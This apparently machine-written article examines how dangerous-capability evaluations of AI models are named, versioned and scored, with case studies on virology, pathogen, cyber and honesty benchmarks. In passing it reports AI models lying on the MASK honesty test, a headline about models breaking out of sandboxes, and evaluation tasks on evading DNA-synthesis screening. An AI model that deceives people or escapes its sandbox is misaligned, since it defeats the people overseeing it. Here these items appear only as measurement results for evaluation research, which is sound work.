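# Naming and cross-referencing dangerous-capability evaluations without a central registry

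## Dangerous-capability evaluations and who names them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent evaluators run them too. Each publishes scores under names it chooses itself, and nobody coordinates the names. Different tests may therefore share a name, which leads readers to compare scores that have little to do with each other. The same test may also have several names, so readers miss scores that belong together. Zoologists, chemists, medical laboratories and computer-security engineers have all faced this problem in their own fields, and their rules are the main precedents for naming AI tests without a central registry.

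This kind of test has no settled name either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "harmful capability evaluations", while OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses the heading "Preparedness evaluations", after the company's framework for severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* uses "maximal capability evaluations" for tests that look for the upper limit of a harmful ability before safeguards are added, and it counts these among "safety evaluations". Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) instead defines a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to its specific capabilities. The distinction matters because a model may refuse to do something it is able to do, and dangerous-capability evaluations concern the ability.

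### Two tests, and the decisions they feed

The Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT, is a set of questions by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The model has to find what went wrong in laboratory work with viruses. Many questions include images, and many depend on practical knowledge that scientists pick up at the bench and rarely write down. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports a score of about 61% for OpenAI's model, against 21.6% for human experts. SecureBio leaves out questions the model refused, so the model's score measures what it knows, not what a member of the public could get out of it.

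For cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that a model has to break into. Its designers planted no deliberate way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error let the models start with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, and that AISI will correct this in later versions. "Zero Energy" will then refer to at least two different tests, and only a version label will distinguish them.

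Developers use such results to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. OpenAI's framework sets two levels of concern, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company tested the model against this threshold. It combined four public benchmarks with two internal ones, had its own experts supervise the model's attacks on a real browser and operating system, and brought in an outside security firm, Irregular. OpenAI concluded that the model met the threshold but still released it, after strengthening its safeguards and describing them in an internal report. The company's Safety Advisory Group made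 a recommendation based on that report, and its leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a biology model it classed as High in the biological and chemical domain, only to approved organisations.

Single scores matter in this process because some tests have their own thresholds. In one test, the model predicts how mutations change a protein called SHP2. OpenAI chose a provisional threshold of 0.60 for this test after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40, and OpenAI regards a low score on the test as a possible sign that a model's Critical-level ability is limited. If a test kept its name but had easier questions or a more generous scoring rule, a model could pass the threshold without having changed.

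### From the test's maker to the published score

One organisation may write a test, run it on a model and publish the score. The security company Gray Swan, for example, which keeps a public record called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, writes its own benchmarks (17 by late 2026), runs new models on them and publishes the results. More often, several organisations share the work.

Specialist evaluators write many of the tests. SecureBio is one such evaluator, and Irregular is another, which used three of its own suites for the work described in its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Developers also write tests, and Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) highlights two recent ones from OpenAI, Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench. Academic researchers often supply the raw material. For Bio-Probe, seven academics provided 21 unpublished experimental results. Governments build some tests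 alone, such as Zero Energy, and others with companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with a US government institute. The institute had just changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

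Anyone who refers to an evaluation can change its name, including its maker. SecureBio now runs both VCT and a revised version, labeled clearly enough as VCT-v2. But its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test appeared in an earlier SecureBio report as the "Human Pathology Capabilities Test", which has the same initials.

Whoever runs a test may alter it. ProtocolQA, by the research organisation FutureHouse, consists of multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory procedures. OpenAI rewrote 108 of them as short-answer questions, which makes them harder, and reports the result as "ProtocolQA Open-Ended". A reader can tell from the added words that this is not the original test, but someone who searches for every ProtocolQA score could still mistake the results for one series.

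Whoever reports the score may also pick a new label. In the same system card, OpenAI lists a test called "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting" and describes it as a set of held-out virology questions from SecureBio, but does not give SecureBio's own name for the set. A reader who knows VCT will suspect a connection but cannot confirm it from that entry. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published at the end of October, still uses both of the company's labels.

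After an evaluation is published, people collect its scores into leaderboards and databases. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found that sources may refer to a benchmark by the name in its original paper, a leaderboard's short form, or an identifier with a version attached.

### The terms, on an invented test

Suppose a university group publishes Sluice, a test of whether a model can break into the control system of a simulated water plant. In each of its 40 tasks, the model must find a string of characters hidden in the system, and its score is the share of tasks it solves. Sluice is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, meant for use on many models. The harness is the software that starts the simulated plant, passes the model's commands to it and checks the answer.

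Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance through prompt wording, choice of tools, number of attempts and sometimes extra training. Developer A allows its model one attempt at each task and reports 45% in its system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, which includes its safety test results. (Some companies call it a "model card" or "model report".) Developer B allows ten attempts, adds a tool for analysing software, and reports 75%.

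"Sluice" is a name, which people may change or use for more than one thing. An identifier is a string that points to exactly one thing. If the university group labels its 40 published tasks SLC-0001 and never uses that label for any other set, SLC-0001 is an identifier for those tasks, whatever people call them.

Developer B printed its result under the heading "Water-Plant Intrusion", which is a synonym for "Sluice", a second name for the same test. A year later the university group drops ten tasks that every model can solve and still calls the remainder Sluice. Meanwhile, an unrelated company gives the name Sluice to a test of whether models leak private data. "Sluice" is now a homonym, one name for different tests. Readers will soon notice the company's test because its subject is so different, but the shortened version is much easier to miss because it is still about water plants and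 still produces a percentage.

Real usage is looser than these definitions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks presented to a model. It notes that others call this a "benchmark" and reserve "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole.

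### Why anyone needs to compare

A regulator who reads the two Sluice results wants to know whether both models are capable enough to be useful to an attacker. If the evaluations are named correctly, she can see that both developers used the same 40 tasks, and can then ask about attempts and tools. If developer B's score is listed under a name she does not recognise, she will not compare the two. If one developer used the shortened version under the same name, she will be misled into comparing scores from different sets of tasks.

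SecureBio belongs to a consortium that won a contract to help the European Commission monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. Part of its task is to build VCT into the Commission's assessment framework. Officials will then have reason to compare their VCT scores with whatever developers have published about virology.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological testing of eight developers and judged benchmarks to be the only type of evaluation that allows easy numerical comparison between companies. But they found that, apart from a few public benchmarks that models had already mastered, outsiders rarely knew how one company's model did on another company's test. A year later, Reuel and colleagues found a similar gap in a collection of more than 100,000 results on AI benchmarks of all kinds: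 for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half the groups. Naming can't explain all of these differences, since some will come from different settings, but anyone looking for the cause first has to establish that the scores come from the same test.

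One way around the problem is to have a single evaluator run the same test on every developer's models. SecureBio does this with VCT, and its chart places models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a single scale. This works as long as evaluators get access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators often have only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and that SecureBio got four business days with GPT-6 Astra, although under the evaluators' own standard an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. With so little time, outside testing cannot replace the developers' own results, which use the developers' own names for the evaluations.

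### What coordination exists in December 2026

Most existing guidance covers how to report a result, with little on what to call the test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, observed that the field had no widely used standard for documenting dangerous-capability evaluations and proposed one for chemical and biological benchmarks. Several evaluation organisations have since adopted AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent testing and covers conflicts of interest. NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments on a draft guide for voluntary use and conceded, on the announcement page for *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

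One piece of official guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses names. It asks evaluators to number the versions of a test consistently, for example as v1.0.0, and to change the first number when the design changes significantly. This would have distinguished the shortened Sluice from the original. It doesn't help when two organisations use the same name for unrelated tests, or when a developer gives someone else's test a new heading.

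There are also partial registers, which are shared lists of some of the tests. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common format for results and a repository to which anyone can contribute. Evaluation Cards, the project of Reuel and colleagues, draws on that repository and comes closest to a naming system. It covers 635 benchmarks, matches variant names to stable identifiers, and keeps a running record of the aliases. This matching happens after publication, and developers still print whatever names they like.

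A code of names would go further by settling who may name a test, how large a change requires a new name, and which name stands when two conflict. No developer appears to have adopted one as of December 2026. The rules in the following sections therefore differ in standing, and each is labelled to show this. "Existing practice" means that some organisation already follows the rule for AI evaluations. "Published proposal" means that someone has proposed it for AI evaluations in print. "Inference" means that the rule comes from another field, such as zoology or chemistry, and has not been tried for AI evaluations.

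## How one name comes to cover different tests, and one test different names

Psychologists ran into this problem with mental tests and named each half of it. In 1904 Edward Thorndike wrote about the "jingle" fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. Truman Kelley added the "jangle" fallacy in 1927, the assumption that two things differ because their names do. Kelley had in mind intelligence and school achievement tests, which he thought measured largely the same thing. A regulator commits the jingle fallacy if she compares one developer's score on the original Sluice with another's on the shortened version, and the jangle fallacy if she passes over developer B's "Water-Plant Intrusion" because she doesn't know the name.

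Thorndike and Kelley were concerned with the trait a test measures. With AI evaluations, readers first need to settle the more basic question of whether two scores come from the same test. Two virology tests with no questions in common might still measure the same skill, but a naming rule can't establish whether they do.

Published reports contain five types of naming failure. An organisation may run part of a test but report it under the full test's name, change a test and keep its name, or score the same questions by a different rule. Two groups may independently give different tests the same name, and one test may circulate under several names.

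### An unstated subset: the Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio reports VCT results on the full set of 322 questions and on a subset of questions that need no image. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a checkpoint (a saved pre-release version) of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and reported 52.0% on the full set, the highest score of any model it had tested until then. It ran the test at least ten times with OpenAI's content filters switched off, and the model refused no questions.

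In the same month, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) listed "VCT" scores of 0.54 for the new model and 0.55 for the older Grok 4. Both scores are higher than SecureBio's figure, but they don't show that either Grok model beat the best model SecureBio had tested, or that xAI had been ahead since the previous summer, because xAI does not name the question set. It describes VCT only as an expert-level multiple-choice benchmark on troubleshooting virology protocols, and mentions neither images nor the number of questions.

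The choice of question set can change a model's score by several points. Suppose a third of the questions have no image, and a model answers 60% of those correctly and 48% of the rest. It then scores 52% on the full set, and its developer could truthfully report either 60% or 52% as its "VCT" score. That eight-point difference is larger than the two- or three-point gap between SecureBio's figure and xAI's, which sampling error might produce even if both used the same set.

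xAI had been more explicit eight months earlier. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company specified "the text-only portion of VCT" and reported 0.60 for the version of Grok 4 that it sells to businesses through a programming interface (API), and 0.71 for the version on its website. The 2026 card gives plain "Grok 4" a score of 0.55, which matches neither. Other entries suggest that the 2026 column refers to the API version. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, Grok 4 has 0.87 in biology and 0.83 in chemistry, exactly the API figures from 2025, while the website version had 0.88 and 0.85. So xAI seems to have carried most of the column over and replaced 0.60 with 0.55 for VCT.

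A move from the text-only subset to the full set would explain a lower score, but the same card contains evidence against it. Grok 4.20 was far better with images than Grok 4. On FigQA, which asks about figures in biology papers, accuracy rose from 0.29 to 0.66, which xAI credits to its multimodal training. If VCT had included the image questions, some of that gain should have appeared there too, but the score fell from 0.55 to 0.54. Perhaps xAI kept the text-only subset and changed the prompt or the scoring. The card is compatible with either reading, so nobody can use these numbers to rank Grok 4.20 against GPT-5.5 or to explain why Grok 4 lost five points.

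The human baseline has a similar problem. In 2025 xAI compared its text-only scores with an expert average of 22.1% and concluded that Grok 4 was superhuman at identifying issues in virology experiments. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the same figure as the experts' average on what it calls the "multimodal virology task". If that average comes from the full set, the model and the experts answered different sets of questions. The gap is so wide that xAI's conclusion would probably still hold, but a closer result would not be reliable.

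| Report | Label for the test | Questions used | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | "text-only portion of VCT" | Text-only subset | Grok 4: 0.60 (API), 0.71 (website) |
| SecureBio, April 2026 | Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Full set of 322, with images | GPT-5.5 checkpoint: 52.0% |
| xAI, April 2026 | "VCT" | Not stated | Grok 4: 0.55; Grok 4.20: 0.54 |
| Anthropic, card for Mythos 5.1 | "multimodal virology (VCT)" | Questions with images; number not stated | Mythos 5.1: 0.58 |

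SecureBio is itself less precise in short summaries. A footnote in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the model's VCT score as about 54% without naming the set. Readers will assume it is the full set, and they are probably right. The footnote does state that the score is for the model without Codex, OpenAI's software for running the model as a coding agent. This matters because SecureBio's charts show the model with Codex.

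Once a label has lost its qualifier, people who compile scores can't easily restore it. LLM Stats' leaderboard page, *Virology Capabilities Test*, describes VCT in almost exactly the same words as xAI. It classes VCT as a "text benchmark", although SecureBio calls it multimodal, and names Grok-4.1 Thinking, the only model listed, as leader with 0.610. Anyone who compares that figure with SecureBio's 52.0% repeats the same mistake with a different Grok model.

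TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks dangerous abilities, ranks models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on VCT, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%, OpenAI's o3 at 44% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 38%. Its compilers chose VCT because Anthropic had written that the major labs share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which they thought brought it closer to an agreed standard across labs. Sharing the questions helps, but it doesn't ensure that every lab runs all of them or marks them the same way. SecureBio's public dashboard is a safer source, since it covers models from nine companies and shows only scores from SecureBio's own evaluations.

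### A changed test under its old name

A developer may have good reasons to alter a test. Anthropic recently rewrote its software for VCT so that it could use the thinking and effort settings of newer models. Anthropic judged the updated version equivalent to the old one and kept the name, but it published scores from both. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and 0.59. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 only on the old version.

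Anthropic does not regard these shifts as meaningful for risk. It treats any score at or above the expert average of 0.221 as notable, and both models score far above that on either version. The shifts can, however, mislead anyone comparing scores over time. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the updated version. Comparing that with Opus 5's 0.59 on the old version makes Mythos 5.1 look slightly weaker at virology, when it scores three points higher than Opus 5 on the updated version. The card contains the information needed to avoid this error, but a spreadsheet with a single "VCT" column does not show which version produced each score.

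xAI's use of MASK is harder to untangle. MASK measures honesty, not a dangerous capability: the tester puts a model in a situation where it has a reason to lie, asks separately what it believes, and counts how often its statements contradict its beliefs. In August 2025 xAI described MASK as a collection of 1,000 questions and reported a dishonesty rate of 0.43 for Grok 4. In April 2026 xAI wrote that it had used "a modified version" of the dataset, without saying what it had modified. The results table still has the heading "MASK". It gives Grok 4.20 a rate of 0.27 and Grok 4 the same 0.43 as before.

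If xAI copied the 0.43 from the older card, it tested the two models on different versions of the test, and some of the apparent improvement could come from the modification. If it ran Grok 4 again, the modified test happened to give the same result to two decimal places. Or xAI may have already used the modified version in 2025 and only disclosed it later. xAI concludes that Grok 4.20 is "significantly more honest" than its predecessor. That may well be true, since a fall from 0.43 to 0.27 is large, but a reader can't tell how much of it comes from the model.

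Anthropic has corrected labels of this kind after publication. The changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview records that, one day after release, the company changed its wording to distinguish its "internal fork of ECI" from the public leaderboard. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability from the research group Epoch AI, and a fork is a copy modified for someone's own use. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed every mention of "OSWorld", a test of how well a model operates a computer, to "OSWorld-Verified", the name of a revised edition. Neither is a dangerous-capability evaluation, but both corrections show how easy it can be to fix a label when the developer knows exactly what it ran. Because of such corrections, copies of the same system card downloaded a few days apart may use different names for the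 same result.

### The same questions under another scoring rule

SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers laboratory work on viruses that its experts consider especially open to misuse. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 64.7%. According to SecureBio, Claude Opus 4 scored higher under a rule that excludes refused questions, but it refused over 90% of the test. If refusals counted as wrong answers, Opus 4 would have scored below 10%, and the GPT-5.5 checkpoint would rank higher.

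A score that leaves out refusals measures what a model knows only if the model answers enough questions and those questions are not unusually easy. SecureBio marks the models with many refusals on its charts. For its agentic tests, in which a model carries out tasks with software tools, it plots scores both with and without refusals. The name "HPCT" doesn't indicate how many questions a model refused or how refusals were scored, so someone who copies only the name and the percentage can end up with either ranking.

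Versions of ProtocolQA differ in answer format as well as scoring. OpenAI uses a short-answer version, while xAI keeps the original multiple-choice format and reports 0.79 for Grok 4.20, equal to the human baseline. A model that guesses will get some multiple-choice questions right but almost no short-answer ones, so a model that scores 0.60 on OpenAI's version might be better at finding faults in a laboratory procedure than one that scores 0.79 on xAI's. xAI correctly uses the original name for the original format, but a reader has to know about both versions to see that their scores should not be plotted on one chart.

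Scoring rules can also change between two reports from one company. Both of xAI's cards include a test, originally from Anthropic, of whether a model gives up its answer when a user suggests a wrong one. In 2025 xAI defined the score as the average relative change in accuracy after a misleading hint. In 2026 xAI defined it as the percentage of responses in which the answer changes. A model that gets 80 out of 100 questions right without hints and 72 with them has a relative drop in accuracy of 10%, but it may have changed only 8 answers, or many more if it also switched between wrong answers. Grok 4 nevertheless scores 0.07 in both cards. xAI probably kept the number and reworded the definition, in which case one of the definitions is wrong for that number.

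The direction of the scale can also mislead readers of MASK scores. xAI defines an honesty score as one minus the rate of lying but reports the dishonesty rate in its table, so Grok 4.20's 0.27 is equivalent to an honesty score of 0.73. Someone who collects "MASK" scores from several companies without checking the direction could rank the most honest model last.

### Two tests called CVE-Bench

In the cases so far, the different versions have a common origin, but CVE-Bench is the name of two separate benchmarks. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public list that gives each known software flaw its own number. One CVE-Bench, published by Zhu and colleagues in 2025, measures whether AI agents can exploit known flaws in web applications. The other, published the same year by Wang, Liu and Xiao, measures whether agents can repair known flaws in open-source software.

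The name fits either test, which is probably why both groups chose it, but the scores mean nearly opposite things to someone assessing risk. A high score on the first is a warning that a model could help an attacker, while a high score on the second suggests that it could help a defender, although skill at repairing flaws may overlap with skill at exploiting them. If a report gives only "CVE-Bench: 60%", readers have to infer from context which test it means. In a section on cyberattacks, most people would guess exploitation, but a database that files results by benchmark name would lack that context and might average the two tests' scores.

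Anthropic has since added a third test with a similar name, CVE Rediscovery, in which a model has to find flaws that others have already found and published. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the benchmark covers 1,829 flaws and that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, against 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. The full name is distinct from CVE-Bench, but "Anthropic's CVE benchmark" could easily become "CVE-Bench" in a news story or a table. Finding, exploiting and repairing a flaw are separate abilities, and a model may be much better at one than at the others.

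Adding author names or a subtitle is enough to tell the two CVE-Benches apart in prose. Deciding which of them, if either, should keep the short name requires a priority rule.

### One test under several names

VCT has several labels, even among people who use it carefully. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 calls it "the VCT CB-1 evaluation". CB-1 is Anthropic's threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. The company's card for Mythos 5.1 also uses "multimodal virology (VCT)" and "the multimodal virology task". TakeoverBench writes "Virology Capability Test", with "Capability" in the singular. A specialist would understand all of these, since nearly all contain "VCT" or a close variant of the full name. OpenAI's "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting"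 contains neither, and its connection with VCT remains a guess.

A test's own maker can use more than one name for it in a single document. SecureBio's April 2026 report expands HPCT with "Pathology" in the summary and with "Pathogen" in the heading above the results. Pathology is the study of disease, so someone who saw only the summary might expect questions about diagnosis or diseased tissue, not laboratory work with viruses. The report also calls another benchmark both "World Class Bio" and "World Class Biology", and SecureBio later added a hyphen. Readers will hardly notice the hyphen, but software that looks for exact matches will treat the variants as separate tests.

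The same goes for Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises in which a model must find a hidden string. xAI spells it both "CyBench" and "Cybench" on a single page, but missing test details are a bigger problem than the spelling. In 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4 solved 43% of the 40 tasks without guidance on intermediate steps, using Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AISI, as the harness. In its 2026 card, xAI repeats that figure beside 53% for Grok 4.20 and again specifies that there was no guidance, but omits the number of tasks and the harness. The two scores are probably comparable, since one company produced both, but comparing the 53% with another developer's Cybench score would require the missing details.

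Some possible synonyms are harder to judge because the descriptions are close but not identical. One of the three tasks in SecureBio's ABC-Bench is "Screening Evasion", in which the model must design fragments of viral DNA that get past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders and can still be reassembled into the target gene. Anthropic reports a SecureBio evaluation called "DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion", in which a model designs fragments that assemble into pathogenic viruses while bypassing suppliers' checks. These look like the same test, or two versions of it. Comparing the published scores doesn't help, because SecureBio gives a mean over ten runs, while Anthropic counts for how many of ten pathogens the model met all five marking criteria. Mythos 5.1 did so for one. Only SecureBio can confirm whether the two names refer to one test, and until it does, a careful compiler would list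 them separately and note that they may be the same.

Cross-referencing can also wrongly merge different tests. In 2025 xAI reported on BioLP-Bench, which it described as a test of identifying issues in biological protocols. The following year it instead reported ProtocolQA, which concerns troubleshooting experiments that have gone wrong. These are separate tests by different authors, and human experts score 38.4% on BioLP-Bench and 79% on ProtocolQA, but the descriptions are similar enough that someone might take ProtocolQA for a new name for BioLP-Bench. The two may measure related skills, which was Kelley's concern, but a chart that joined Grok 4's 0.47 on BioLP-Bench to Grok 4.20's 0.79 on ProtocolQA would wrongly present the difference as a measured gain in ability.

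### How often reported scores disagree

These cases show that confusion happens, but not how common it is. The best available figures come from the audit that accompanied Evaluation Cards in June 2026, for which Reuel and colleagues drew on public results from 30 organisations. Of the 49,865 pairings, 98.2% had a single reporter, and only about 900 had a second report. For most published scores, then, nobody can check for a naming problem by comparing them with someone else's results.

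The audit found 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of these (51.9%), the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. Among all pairings with more than one reporter, only 7.2% had such a difference. The higher figure is more relevant to a reader comparing two supposedly equivalent scores, but it rests on a small sample. The threshold is also crude because it is the same for every benchmark and doesn't account for sampling error, so two honest runs of a short test may exceed it by chance.

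Different names or versions account for some of these disagreements, though the audit does not establish how many. Reuel and colleagues give an example from mathematics, in which GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" was for one section of MATH-500, a version of that benchmark. That score would differ from one on the full benchmark even if neither organisation had made a mistake. In other cases, the test is the same but the model version or settings differ. Grok 4's scores of 0.60 and 0.71 on the text-only part of VCT came from two versions of one product. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs capability assessments at maximum reasoning effort, so an outside evaluator using an ordinary setting could expect a lower score on the same test.

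A single evaluator can publish figures that seem to conflict even when the test's name stays the same. In April 2026, SecureBio reported that a GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 53.2% on World Class Bio. SecureBio also reported 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and said this was about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored roughly 59%. A better test name would not explain the six-point difference, which may exist because OpenAI improved the model between that checkpoint and its release, or because SecureBio ran or scored the test differently.

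Readers usually cannot trace the cause from the published record. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the measurement. Without those settings, a reader who finds two different scores under one name cannot tell whether the organisations ran different tests or ran the same test differently.

The audit's percentages also do not carry over directly to dangerous-capability evaluations, because most of the benchmarks in the collection measure other things, such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Second reports may be even rarer for dangerous-capability tests, since many are private and outsiders cannot run them. But a few organisations, such as SecureBio, test models from many companies, so some of their benchmarks are better covered than average. Nobody has published the equivalent count for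 dangerous-capability tests alone.

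## What must be stated with a name before two scores can be compared

A full designation gives a test's name, version, subset, scoring rule and way of running. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) comes close to giving one for CVE-Bench. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks in version 1.0 because it had trouble moving the benchmark onto its own systems. It told the model what to achieve but did not describe the flaw to exploit or provide the application's source code. The score is the success rate on a single attempt, measured over three runs.

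A reader can tell from this that OpenAI used the benchmark about exploiting flaws, not the one of the same name about repairing them. She can also work out how much the six missing tasks could change a score. A model that solved 17 of the 34 tasks would score 50%, but its score on all 40 could be anywhere from 42.5% to 57.5%.

Few published scores come with this much detail. For results that both a developer and an outside party had reported, Reuel and colleagues found that the outside parties stated 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers stated none.

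### What belongs to the test and what to the run

Some parts of a designation describe the test, and others describe a particular run of it. A part describes the test if the test's maker could have written it down before any model took the test. The university group that made Sluice could have specified the 40 tasks and the rule that the score is the share solved. It could not have known that developer B would allow ten attempts and add a tool for analysing software, so those details describe B's run.

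Whether two scores can be compared depends on facts about the test, while facts about the run help explain why the scores differ. A name should depend only on the test, since otherwise every new run would need its own name. This distinction is an inference for AI evaluations, but laboratory medicine has used a similar distinction for decades.

| Part of the designation | Test or run? |
|---|---|
| Version | Test |
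| Subset | Test |
| Scoring rule | Test |
| Attempts | Test, if one success in several tries earns the point; run, if the evaluator averages the tries |
| Treatment of refusals | Test for the rule; run for the number of refusals |
| Tools and harness | Test, if the maker prescribes them; otherwise run |
| Safeguards on or off | Run |

Repeated attempts can change what a score means or only make it more precise, depending on how evaluators use them. OpenAI's cyber range consists of simulated networks that a model has to break into, and the model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. A model with a one-in-ten chance on each trial would pass about 81% of the time. Under the single-attempt rule that OpenAI uses for CVE-Bench, the same model would score 10%. Averaging over more runs, by contrast, doesn't change the expected score and only makes the measured score more precise.

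A score depends on how the evaluator counts refusals. Suppose a model takes a 60-question test, gets 43 questions right and refuses 6. It scores 71.7% if refusals count as failures and 79.6% if the evaluator leaves them out, as SecureBio does on its question sets. If refusals count as successes, it scores 81.7%. OpenAI publishes this last kind of score alongside the ordinary one for its own 60-question test of hands-on biological knowledge, to avoid underestimating what the model knows. Its threshold on that test is 80%, which the model in this example would reach only if refusals count as successes, the most cautious of the three rules.

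Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a refusal. SecureBio ran the GPT-5.5 checkpoint on ABLE, a set of protein-design tasks for agents. In one task, the model wrote in every run that it would not help, but then carried on and earned some credit. SecureBio's refusal-corrected score discards every run with such a statement, so on that task the model had a raw score above zero and no corrected score.

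"Safeguards off" is ambiguous too, because a model may have both external content filters and trained refusals. OpenAI switched off the filters for the GPT-5.5 checkpoint, but it still refused, wholly or in part, 23% of the attempts at evading DNA-synthesis screening. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio tested both the launch candidate and a "railfree" variant, which lacks the trained refusals as well. The launch candidate refused the screening-evasion task outright, and the railfree variant achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded. A designation should state whether the filters were on and whether the model retained its trained refusals.

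Tools matter more on some tests than on others. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World Class Bio, a set of written questions, with and without OpenAI's Codex software. A model that couldn't execute commands could hardly start a hacking exercise.

### How laboratory medicine draws the line

Hospitals that exchange blood-test results need to know whether two laboratories measured the same thing. Many use LOINC (Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes), a system the Regenstrief Institute began in 1994. LOINC has a central registry, which AI evaluation lacks, but its rules for what goes into a name would work without one.

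A LOINC name has six parts:

- the component, or what the laboratory measures, such as glucose
- the property, such as mass per volume or moles per volume
- the timing, such as a single moment or a 24-hour collection
- the system, usually the specimen, such as serum or urine
- the scale, which separates numerical results from ranked categories or free text
- the method, which is optional.

LOINC code 2345-7, for example, stands for the mass of glucose per volume of serum or plasma at one moment, reported as a number, with no method specified. The equivalent measurement in urine has the code 2350-7, or 5792-7 if it is made with a test strip. The strip has its own code because it is a cruder technique, and a doctor may need to interpret its result differently. LOINC codes specify the method only where it affects interpretation in this way, so two laboratories with different but equally good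 analysers can use the same code.

The name also leaves out the instrument, the place of testing, the urgency of the request and the person who checked the result. Laboratories send such details in other fields of the same message. The facts about a run of an AI evaluation should likewise accompany the name without being part of it.

The rule on methods also carries over to AI tests, though this is again an inference. The way of answering belongs in a test's name when it changes how a reader should understand a given score. ProtocolQA's name should therefore include whether the format is multiple-choice or short-answer, but it need not include a change of harness that leaves scores the same.

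People can misapply even a good naming scheme. Each laboratory has to match its own test names to LOINC codes. Lin, Vreeman and colleagues (2012), in *Auditing consistency and usefulness of LOINC use among three large institutions*, compared how three American organisations had done so. They found roughly a hundred pairs of codes used in contradictory ways between any two of the organisations. Many more pairs were usable for exchange, but some only with a loss of meaning, as when one organisation had chosen a code that specified the test method and the other had chosen one that didn't. In a 2020 survey of laboratories that run clotting and heart tests, Stram and colleagues found that about a fifth of the reported codes were wrong.

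These laboratories were describing their own tests and had a published guide. An outsider who assigns a designation from a sentence in a system card has less information, so it is better if whoever ran the test writes the designation and others copy it.

### Five levels, and what agents add

Among existing schemes for AI, Evaluation Cards has the closest equivalent to a structured name. Reuel and colleagues place every score on a path with up to five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. A family is a group of benchmarks with a common subject or origin. A composite combines several benchmarks under one heading, though not every benchmark belongs to one. A benchmark has a defined dataset and scoring method. A split is a part of the benchmark, such as the algebra questions, and the metric is the scoring rule, such as accuracy or success on the first attempt.

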